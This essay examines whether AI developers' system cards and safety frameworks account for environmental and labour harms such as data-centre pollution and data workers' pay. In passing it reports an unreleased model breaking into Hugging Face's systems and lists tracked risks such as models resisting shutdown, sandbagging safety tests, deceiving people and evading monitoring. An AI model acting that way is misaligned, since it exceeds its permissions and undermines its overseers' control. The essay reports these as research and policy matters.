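# The Ethical Responsibility of AI Developers for Environmental and Social Harms That Their Model Documents Leave Out

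## What developers publish about a model, and what running one involves

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each release that describes what the model can do, how they tested it for danger and which uses they forbid. The model also depends on minerals, chips, electricity, water and a great deal of human labour, and any of these can bring harm to people who never use it. Whether developers are responsible for that harm, and whether their safety documents should cover it, depends partly on facts about power stations and pay rates, and partly on what one thinks a safety document is for.

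The developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release. The operator is the company that runs the data centre that hosts the model. The two may be the same firm, and it matters a good deal whether they are.

### Cards, frameworks and evaluations

The model card is the oldest of the documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model carry a record of one or two pages. Eight of the paper's nine authors were at Google, and they presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to failures that had come to light only after release, and the documentation, where there was any, had given buyers almost no warning. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems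 made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

Their remedy was to report test results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups. They explain the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired both women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories. A model's average accuracy can likewise hide poor results for Black women.

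The template has nine headings: basic facts about the model, its intended uses, factors that may change its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, and closing caveats and advice. It lists "environmental conditions", such as bad lighting, as something that may change how well the model works, not as something the model may damage. Mitchell and colleagues mention the pay of people who label data, but assign it to a separate document about the dataset. They include "impacted individuals" among the intended readers, meaning people who experience a model's effects and might use the card to seek a remedy. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a worry that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

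It would be unfair to call these omissions an oversight, because Mitchell and colleagues were writing for people deciding whether a model suits a task, and they left their list of headings open to additions. The template's weak spot was the ethics heading, which has no prompts under it in their summary. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) suggests that published cards contain little about ethics, possibly because the original template introduced the subject as a vague concept near the end.

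A system card also covers the product built around the model, including its filters, monitoring and tools. In *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on a software company's blog, Fakier tentatively identifies the first as the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and notes that researchers at Meta had used the term earlier. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic began publishing them too. The documents have since grown from one or two pages to a couple of hundred.

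Most of that bulk consists of evaluations, which are structured tests that yield evidence about a model's abilities, behaviour or effects. One example tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. Evaluators stage many such attacks and count how often the model resists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a resistance rate of 99.79%, up from 96.23%. In tests of this form, the model receives a prompt or a task, and a person or a program grades its output. Such a test cannot measure how many litres of water a model uses, however well it is designed, although the word "evaluation" could also cover a measurement of electricity per request.

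A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. It applies across models, whereas a card covers one release. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the number had more than doubled that year. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, which then required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored its work and paused any workload that did not comply. A harm that a framework covers can therefore delay a release, while a harm that appears only in a card may only inform readers.

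The law now requires developers to publish some of this information. According to Latham & Watkins' briefing *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and reports on capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it wanted developers to take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". Taken alone, that phrase could cover air pollution or depleted wells, but the framework the law requires concerns catastrophic risks.

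### One system card from front to back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 and is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same language model with different safeguards. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser limits in fields such as biology.

The document opens with a summary and five pages of contents, followed by a three-page introduction covering training data, hired workers, the rules for users and outside testing. In the next 31 pages, Anthropic applies its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to assess how far the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how much it could speed up AI research, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with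 a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

The next 14 pages cover hacking, followed by 18 on harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias and elections, and 13 on models that act by themselves on a computer. In the longest part, the 49-page alignment assessment, Anthropic examines whether the model deceives people, ignores constraints or evades monitoring. Another 27 pages cover model welfare, meaning whether the model has interests of its own and how it fares. The card ends with 40 pages of capability scores and an appendix.

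No heading in the table of contents mentions energy, water, carbon or hardware. The passage on training describes the data, the web crawler that gathers some of it and the later tuning of the model's behaviour, but gives no location, duration or electricity use. The closest the summary comes to resource use is a price comparison, in which Anthropic says the new model matches or beats its predecessor on coding tests at roughly half the cost per task.

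The card has two sentences about the workers. Anthropic hires them through data work platforms to compare answers, run safety evaluations and deliberately attack the model. It writes that it will work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow the wellness standards in its contracts. The two sentences give no pay rate, country or headcount. The card also has 27 pages on the model's welfare. Comparing the two is a little harsh, because the card is about the model and not the workers, but that choice of subject determines most of what a reader will learn.

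OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra appeared two days later and has a similar structure. Its section on data and training has three short paragraphs and nothing on hardware, energy or labour. Elsewhere, OpenAI explains that it now runs a monitor for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". More computation uses more electricity, so this safety measure adds to the model's physical footprint, though the company presents the extra computation as an expense.

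The system cards for the November releases look much the same in outline. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moves from data and training to biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic's next card, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through by section number in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, moves from training and scaling policy to cyber, safeguards and agents. Two companies are a small sample, and audits across many developers give a better idea of what the documents contain.

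### From the mine to the scrapyard

In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) trace the AI supply chain from natural resources through hardware, computing infrastructure and data to models and their deployment, as well as labour and finance. They wrote the review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety. They argue that the safe adoption of AI depends on creating it safely as well as using it safely. They gathered 333 sources, including news reports and newsletters, in 20 days of searching, so the review is more useful as an overview than as a source of measurements.

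The chain begins with metals. Servers contain metals such as copper, aluminium, gold and tantalum, and backup batteries may contain lithium or cobalt. Mining companies dig the ore, and smelters refine it, often in another country. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor, and a foundry, most often the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. That takes hundreds of steps and uses a lot of electricity, very pure water and hazardous chemicals. Other firms supply the memory and assemble the servers.

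Data work is the paid labour of labelling training data, rating a model's answers and moderating content. Developers buy much of it from platforms and outsourcing firms, so the workers rarely have a contract with the developer.

To train a model, the developer feeds text through thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the text better. Further training turns the model into an assistant. Everyday use, which engineers call inference, means running the finished weights again for each small piece of text the model produces, so a model that reasons at length before answering needs more computation per question. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model.

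Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the operator has to remove. Fans and sealed liquid loops need power to do this. Evaporating water saves some of that power but uses up the water, so an operator can often reduce its use of either electricity or water by using more of the other. The electricity comes from the grid or from generators on the site. After some years the operator retires the servers, sells those it can and sends the rest to recyclers.

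| Step | Who usually controls it | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Mining companies, smelters | Very little directly; its demand for hardware counts |
| Chip manufacture | Chip designers, foundries, server makers | Which chips to buy or rent; a few developers design their own |
| Data work | Labelling platforms, outsourcing firms | The tasks, the deadlines and the contract terms |
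| Training | The developer | The size of the model, the length of the run, often the place |
| Everyday use | The developer and its customers | Default settings, prices, how long the model reasons |
| Power and cooling | The operator, with electricity and water utilities | Which operator and which region to sign with |
| Disposal | The operator, then resale and recycling contractors | How soon it wants newer hardware |

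The table describes a developer that rents its computing, as Anthropic has largely done from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres on chips it designed, so for Gemini most of what the table lists under the operator belongs under the developer. Two models of the same size could do the same physical damage even if one developer had much more power to prevent it than the other.

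Outsiders have trouble following the chain. Coldicutt and colleagues call its opacity "a structural barrier to safety" and argue that explaining a model's output to its user cannot make up for missing information about the earlier stages. A hospital that buys an AI service can ask the developer for a system card, but it would struggle to find out where the servers' cooling water comes from.

### Harms outside the description

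A harm is outside the description if it comes from making or running the model and would occur even if every answer the model gave were harmless. If a model never misled anyone, never helped an attacker and treated every group alike, the generator next to the data centre would still burn gas, and the labeller who spent last year sorting violent videos would still have the memories. Harms through outputs, such as a recipe for a poison, a biased ranking of job applicants or bad medical advice, don't meet this test because they wouldn't occur if the model's answers were harmless.

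"Answer" has to include what a model does as well as what it writes. If a model breaks into a stranger's server during its developer's tests, the harm occurs during development, but it results from the model's own action, so it counts as a harm from the model's outputs.

Harm to the people whom developers pay to provoke a model into vile replies is harder to classify. It seems more sensible to treat it as a harm of data work, even though it strictly comes from a model's output, because the developer commissioned that output and paid someone to read it as a step in making the product.

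The term classifies harms by how they come about, not by whether a particular card mentions them. Working conditions remain outside the description even though Anthropic includes two sentences on its workers, and electricity use would remain outside it even if a developer published the figure. The distinction does not separate technical harms from social ones either. Distributive harm, which lies in how burdens and benefits fall on different groups, can occur inside or outside the description. A face recognition system that fails on dark skin does distributive harm through its outputs, and model cards began as a way to expose such failures. Coldicutt and colleagues give examples of distributive harm outside the description. A data centre that makes one workplace more productive may contribute to a shortage of drinking water in the community next to it, and a camera system that protects workers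 on a dangerous site may rely on badly paid people elsewhere who labelled its images.

There are several separate disputes about harms of this kind. One is whether safety frameworks and evaluations capture them at all. Another is how large they are and who bears them. A third is what would make a developer responsible when another company owns the generator or employs the labeller. The last is whether any of the proposed ways of counting these harms would work.

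Customers' harmful uses are the borderline case. Suppose an oil company asks a model to interpret a seismic survey, gets an accurate answer and drills a field it would otherwise have missed. The extra emissions do not come from making or running the model, so they fail the first half of the definition. They do not clearly count as harmful outputs either, because an evaluator would find nothing wrong with the answer. The same difficulty arises when an employer uses a model's good work to dismiss half an office's staff. The developer has some influence, because it writes the rules on use and chooses its customers, but the customer takes the decisive step. Such cases need a separate account, because adding them to the data centre's electricity use would combine the developer's own consumption with the effects of its customers' choices. If they were added, there would also be a case for including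 the benefits of customers' uses, such as the power a grid company saves with a model's help. The developer has the same relation to the grid company as to the oil company.

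## Which harms count in safety frameworks

A system card can omit a harm simply because nobody thought to include it, but in safety frameworks companies explicitly define the harms they intend to address. Those definitions determine which dangers can delay a release. Most require that a harm be large enough, measured for example by the number of deaths, and that it result from something the model can do. Pollution from data centres might be large enough, but it is much less likely to meet the second requirement because it comes from the computing used to train and run the model.

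### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which a footnote defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says there that it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work also deals with lesser harms.

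The company applies the framework to abilities. It follows three of them closely, under the name Tracked Categories: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. An ability joins this group if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path, made possible by advanced AI, from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
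3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario ends in harm above the footnote's bar.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible remedy could avert it.

Abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm go on a second list, the Research Categories. Examples are a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to underperform deliberately on safety tests. Both lists contain only model abilities, so a proposal to add data-centre emissions would face difficulty even before anyone applied the criteria.

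OpenAI doesn't exclude a risk just because the harm would come through a long causal chain. For example, it tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. That does no harm in itself, but progress might then outpace the company's ability to oversee it, perhaps irreversibly.

The framework's current text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has said it will change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for closer monitoring, stronger evidence that models behave as intended, and tighter security. None of these plans would add a new kind of harm to the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was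 still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*.

### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53 sets much lower thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

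The definition also requires the model to do at least one of three things in the incident. It may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the gas turbines beside a data centre explode during a training run and kill 60 people. This is a single incident with enough deaths to meet the law's definition, but the definition does not cover it because the model did none of the three things. The definition would cover the same number of deaths if a model acting on its own broke into a chemical plant's control system and released a poison into a river. The law therefore allows for damage to rivers or air, but excludes nearly every cause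 of that damage except the model's own conduct.

OpenAI addresses this law and the EU's in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework defines systemic risk as any substantial danger of severe harm that OpenAI can foresee from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models, "including" harms that meet the single-incident test. Its version of that test mentions 50 fatalities but omits the statute's serious injuries. The word "development" could, on its own, cover the electricity used in a training run, but electricity doesn't fit any of the four categories OpenAI currently addresses: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

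In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigned it instead to the Model Spec (which describes how models should behave), limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The subject returned, as manipulation, in the 2026 document, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy laws and codes that cover it. That framework includes a harm that OpenAI does not yet know how to test for. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it.

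### What other developers leave to other policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for the worst potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It gives no casualty figure, and Anthropic deals with California's thresholds in a separate document. Anthropic says it considers other risks important too, and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". It wants to keep the policy focused rather than list every obligation the company has. The revisions that Anthropic (2026) lists on its website adjust thresholds, reviews and wording, and none extends the policy beyond catastrophic risk.

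The other large developers make much the same division. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" and leaves other risks to Google's wider responsibility practices. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), leaves a broader set of risks to the company's general AI governance.

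Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would contribute to carrying out a threat scenario in one of three areas. Its method can look more open at first because it starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that might produce them. Meta also holds workshops to find outcomes it has missed.

| Framework | How it describes the harm | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement |
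| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident | Hacking, weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic | Existential threats, destabilised global systems; no figure | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" and, at a lower tier, "significant"; no figure for either in its glossary | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
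| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes specific to each area | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control |

xAI's Risk Management Framework, in the version of August 2025, covered malicious use and loss of control. It is one of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first element METR finds in common is a set of thresholds at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk. The industry disagrees about how many deaths make a catastrophe, or whether to give a number at all, and agrees almost completely that a model's abilities are the thing to watch.

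### The European code

The EU's AI Act is the most promising source of a wider definition. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it defines that risk partly by foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

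Under the safety chapter, a developer first lists the risks that could stem from its model. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types of risk to start from and examples to consider, including risks to the environment. The developer then checks each risk against the essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The full assessment covers only the risks that meet these requirements.

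Four risks are exempt from this check because Appendix 1.4 obliges every signatory to assess them: weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. These are also the four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

A signatory therefore has to consider environmental harms but can exclude pollution from power generation at the next step, because it doesn't seem specific to high-impact capabilities. A gas plant emits the same pollution whether it powers the world's best model, a mediocre one or a video service.

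Signatories must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including serious harm to the environment, which they must report within 15 days. But the Act counts such harm only when an incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to it. If a model running a waterworks released untreated sewage, the developer might have to report it. The definition does not seem to cover harm from generators that run all summer as their owner intended, because they are not malfunctioning.

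The Act can also reasonably be read the other way. Its first article includes environmental protection among the Act's aims, and air pollution is a public health problem. The capability requirement is also less of a barrier than it looks. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Electricity use rises with the number of operations, so the computation that brings a model under these rules is also a main cause of its environmental footprint. The Code also names environmental harm, which may suggest that such harm can sometimes qualify as a systemic risk.

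A developer's lawyer might answer that this doesn't follow, because a model can damage the environment through its abilities, as in the waterworks example, so the drafters had a reason to name the environment even on the narrow reading. Counting operations is also only a rough way to detect capability. An efficient model can match a wasteful one while using much less electricity, and a model with a billion users can pollute more than a more capable one with few users. The lawyer's reading fits the wording better, though only the EU's courts could settle the question.

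Which harms count depends heavily on the capability clause. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code. Its summary defines systemic risk in one sentence, which keeps the Act's list of public interests that a model might foreseeably harm on a large scale but omits the capability clause. Under this shorter definition, there would be a good case for including air pollution.

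### Systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, used "systemic risks" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean broad social risks that go beyond the capabilities of any individual model. It gave the environment its own section under that heading, alongside labour markets, market concentration, privacy and copyright. The report's experts, a large group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged general-purpose AI to be a moderate but fast-growing contributor to environmental damage through its energy use and emissions.

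The second report, of February 2026, has no section on environmental harm. Its chapters on systemic risk cover labour markets and human autonomy. Its scope is narrower than the first report's, covering only emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which is close to the line that the companies draw. The omission reflects that decision about scope and is not a finding that environmental harm had shrunk. Still, a government official who relied on the 2026 edition alone would find no chapter on a subject that the 2025 edition treated as one of the main social risks.

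### An air pollution estimate against the criteria

An example helps show which parts of a definition exclude a harm. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated that air pollution from US data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths and more than $20 billion in public health costs a year by 2030. These projections cover all data centres in the country, including those that handle bank records and films, so no single developer is responsible for more than part of the harm.

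OpenAI's five criteria apply only to abilities, but air pollution from power stations and diesel generators would meet the first, which is that the risk be plausible. Both emit fine particles and gases that cause heart and lung disease, and this causal path is better established than the one from a chatbot to a biological attack.

This harm fails the second criterion as OpenAI words it, because no test of what a model can do would track the number of deaths. Researchers could estimate the harm using electricity meters, emissions monitors and models of where the smoke goes, but OpenAI's criterion calls specifically for capability evaluations.

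Severity depends on the period counted, which the footnote doesn't specify. In a single year, 1,300 deaths fall short of "thousands", but two years would bring 2,600. The cost would take ten years to reach $200 billion, and much of it is a value placed on the deaths themselves, so it isn't a separate harm. A developer that accounted for a tenth of the total would have a share of 130 deaths a year and take about 15 years to reach 2,000. Few models stay in service for even three years. Counting by model or by developer can make almost any shared harm look minor, so the result calls for caution, but that doesn't justify holding one company responsible for the whole industry's pollution.

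The estimate most clearly fails the fourth criterion, that the harm be "net new". Burning coal and gas killed people long before 2021, and in far greater numbers. Perhaps many of the estimated deaths would not occur without the AI boom, but an outcome is "net new" only if it would be impossible without advanced AI. Under a criterion based on additional deaths, the result would be different.

The harm isn't instantaneous either, since it builds up over years of breathing polluted air. It also isn't irremediable in OpenAI's sense, because an operator can fit filters, buy cleaner power or switch the generators off, and the air clears within days or weeks. The criterion concerns whether anyone can still act once the harm has begun, even though the deaths it causes can't be reversed. Carbon dioxide would come closer to meeting this criterion because much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries,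 but it would still fail the fourth criterion.

The estimate doesn't qualify under California's law because its 1,300 deaths are a statistical total across many places and a whole year, and no single incident caused them. It is even further from meeting Anthropic's definition, since even the full national figure is far from threatening human existence. The estimate meets the plausibility criterion and comes close to the severity threshold, but the criteria on novelty, speed and the kind of test exclude it.

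### How wide should "safety" be?

Developers defend the narrow definitions mainly by arguing that a short list keeps attention on the worst outcomes, that a framework needs things that developers can test, and that other teams and laws deal with the other harms.

The argument for limiting frameworks to a few harms is serious. A framework is useful because it can make a company do something expensive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. A company is more likely to take such steps for a few dangers that everyone recognises as grave. If a framework had forty thresholds, some model would always be crossing one of them, and managers would get used to approving exceptions.

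The possible scale of the worst cases also supports this. OpenAI writes that a new biological agent of the most dangerous class could cause millions of deaths. If a safeguard lowers the chance of an attack that kills two million people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 2,000 lives on average. That is more than the estimated number of deaths each year from the pollution of all US data centres combined. However, nobody can check that reduction, and by the same calculation, the pollution is not trivial compared with the risks that frameworks cover.

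The need for focus justifies a separate, higher threshold for catastrophes, but it doesn't explain why lesser harms should have no threshold at all. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, to catch risks that are significant but not severe. It applies proportionate safeguards at this tier, which follows the principle in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) of addressing risks according to their severity. The new tier still covers only what models can do, but it suggests that a company can add a lesser category without weakening the main one.

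Leaving out ordinary harms is a particular problem for Anthropic, which describes its policy as part of how it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. Its Risk Reports are also supposed to explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. If Anthropic counts everything good that people do with a model but counts only catastrophes as harms, the comparison is biased towards release. Anthropic could fix this by including ordinary harms or by describing the comparison more modestly.

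Measurability is a weaker ground for leaving out pollution. Kilowatt-hours are easier to count than a model's willingness to deceive, although it is hard to decide how much of a data centre's electricity to attribute to a given model. Developers also accept categories that they can't measure well. Manipulation is one, and OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It includes them because the risk seems important enough to justify poor measurements for now. Defenders of the narrow scope can fairly reply that an unreliable test is more tolerable when the possible harm is enormous, but that is an argument about severity rather than measurability.

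Other rules already cover many of these harms. In many countries a data centre needs a permit for its generators, and employers must obey labour law. Environmental agencies also know much more about turbines than an AI company's safety team does. If a model's safety framework regulated turbines too, two authorities might give conflicting orders, and the less competent one might prevail. This is probably the best reason for keeping pollution out of the rules that can halt a release. A halt is also a clumsy remedy, because pollution grows with use and depends on the source of the power. Limiting emissions or using a cleaner supply would deal with it more directly.

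Developers seldom show which of their other policies covers which harm. Anthropic's Usage Policy governs what customers may do with its models and doesn't cover the fuel its suppliers burn. Meta and Google DeepMind refer in general terms to wider practices. OpenAI did better when it removed persuasion from its framework, because it named where it would address the subject, so outsiders could check whether it had. Developers could do the same for electricity, water and data work in a paragraph. Public law also has gaps, since a permit covers one site and one operator. An official who approves some generators has no duty to work out a model's total harm across a dozen sites, and no power to tell its developer to train a smaller one.

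Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. Coldicutt and colleagues want it to cover how companies create AI. Someone who works on biological weapons may worry that such a broad meaning would let a company offset a dangerous model with a good recycling programme. People who live near turbines that power a data centre may worry instead that when a company calls its model safe, the public will assume the air is safe too.

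The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil flight, covers airworthiness in one annex and noise and engine emissions in another. A new airliner has to meet both sets of standards before it carries passengers, so a quiet engine cannot make up for a weak wing. AI developers' safety frameworks are something like the airworthiness annex. Developers could add a separate set of standards for environmental and social harms, with its own specialists, units and remedies, without changing the thresholds for catastrophic harms.

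## What developers test and report

A developer that leaves pollution and labour out of its safety framework could still report on them in the system card or technical report that accompanies a new model. Several research groups have reviewed large numbers of these documents and found that developers mostly don't, and environmental reporting has become rarer since 2022. EU law now requires developers to record how much energy a model uses, but not to publish the figure.

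### Scores for 186 release reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. It looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind training data and content moderation.

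A report got 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer reached the result. For environmental costs, a developer could earn 1 just by naming its chips and the length of the training run, because a reader could make a rough estimate from those. Individual researchers scored the reports and others spot-checked the scores, but nobody measured agreement between scorers, so small differences between companies mean little.

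The developers' reports scored 0.72 on average, and the outsiders' evaluations 2.62. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the team found most of the outside studies by searching for each subject. A study of bias was included because it measured bias, while a developer's report had to cover all seven subjects to score well. Still, the gap is large. In the team's statistical analysis, the odds of a more detailed score on environmental costs were about 19 times lower for a developer than for an outsider. Labour was the exception, with no clear difference between the two groups, because outsiders hardly report on it either.

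The averages for some of the better-known companies vary a great deal:

| Company | Releases scored | Environmental costs (0–3) | Data and moderation labour (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Stability AI | 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Google | 15 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 0.88 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cohere | 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0 | 0 |
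| Mistral | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These scores measure reporting, not harm. A company could earn full marks for precisely describing an enormous footprint, while another could get 0 for a model it trained on a few dozen chips. Reuel and colleagues also checked only whether the information was there, not whether the method behind it was sound. Meta, for example, scored high even though readers need to know some carbon accounting to interpret its figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's model card for Llama 4, which puts training emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The card then gives a second total of zero, on the grounds that Meta matches all its electricity use with clean energy. Meta still reports much more than Anthropic or xAI.

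Google's average of 1.0 hides a difference between its two families of models. The first three generations of Gemma, which anyone can download and run, scored 2, 2 and 1 on environmental costs. Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, which power Google's own products, all scored 0 at release. Google evidently knew how to report on energy and emissions, since it did so for its smaller models. Wan and colleagues notice a similar pattern across the industry, with developers disclosing the least about computing for the models that probably took the most of it to train.

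Reuel and colleagues found that environmental information on Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared roughly six to eighteen months after release. The information is still useful to researchers, but by then many customers have already chosen a model and built products on it.

### The fall since 2022

Reuel and colleagues say that environmental reporting began to decline in the third quarter of 2023, but their quarterly figures look more like two separate drops. Weighted by the number of releases, the average environmental score was about 1.6 in 2022, 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025.

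The first drop is probably due in part to a change in which companies were releasing models. The collection has 17 releases from 2022 and 74 from 2024, and many of the newcomers had never reported anything on the subject, so the average could fall even if no company changed its habits. But some companies did report less. Google's GLaM, a language model from December 2021, scored 3, while Google's flagship models from 2023 to 2025 scored 1 or 0. Meta kept scoring 3 on the environment for nearly every release but reported less on bias, where it scored 3 up to Llama 2 and no higher than 1 afterwards. Companies seem to drop different subjects, which makes a single cause less likely.

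Reporting on labour has been poor throughout. Only about 12% of the developers' reports mentioned data or moderation work, and none of the 33 releases from April to September 2025 scored a point for it. The best example is Google's May 2023 report on PaLM 2, which scored the full 3 points. Google's score then fell to 2 for its next flagship, Gemini 1.0, 1 for Gemini 1.5, and 0 for Gemini 2.0.

### Thirteen companies and the cards of 2026

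In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues check the main model of each of these companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people score every item separately, and in the 2025 edition they agreed 89% of the time. To meet three of the indicators, a developer must disclose the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of its final training run. For another, it must disclose how much the workers who produce training data earn, where they are and what protections they have.

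Ten of the thirteen companies disclosed nothing on energy, carbon or water: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other three, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave energy and water figures for training, and Meta gave its emissions. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind a model, including the one on data workers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three.

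A developer that rents its computing might reply that only the cloud company knows how much electricity it used, so Wan and colleagues generally gave a developer the point if it said that it lacked the figure and named the company that held it. The ten companies did not earn the points that way either.

The two audits seem to disagree about Writer. Reuel and colleagues gave it 0 for environmental costs based on what it published at release, but Writer supplied its figures to the index in a report it prepared on request. So at least some developers have the numbers and publish them only when asked.

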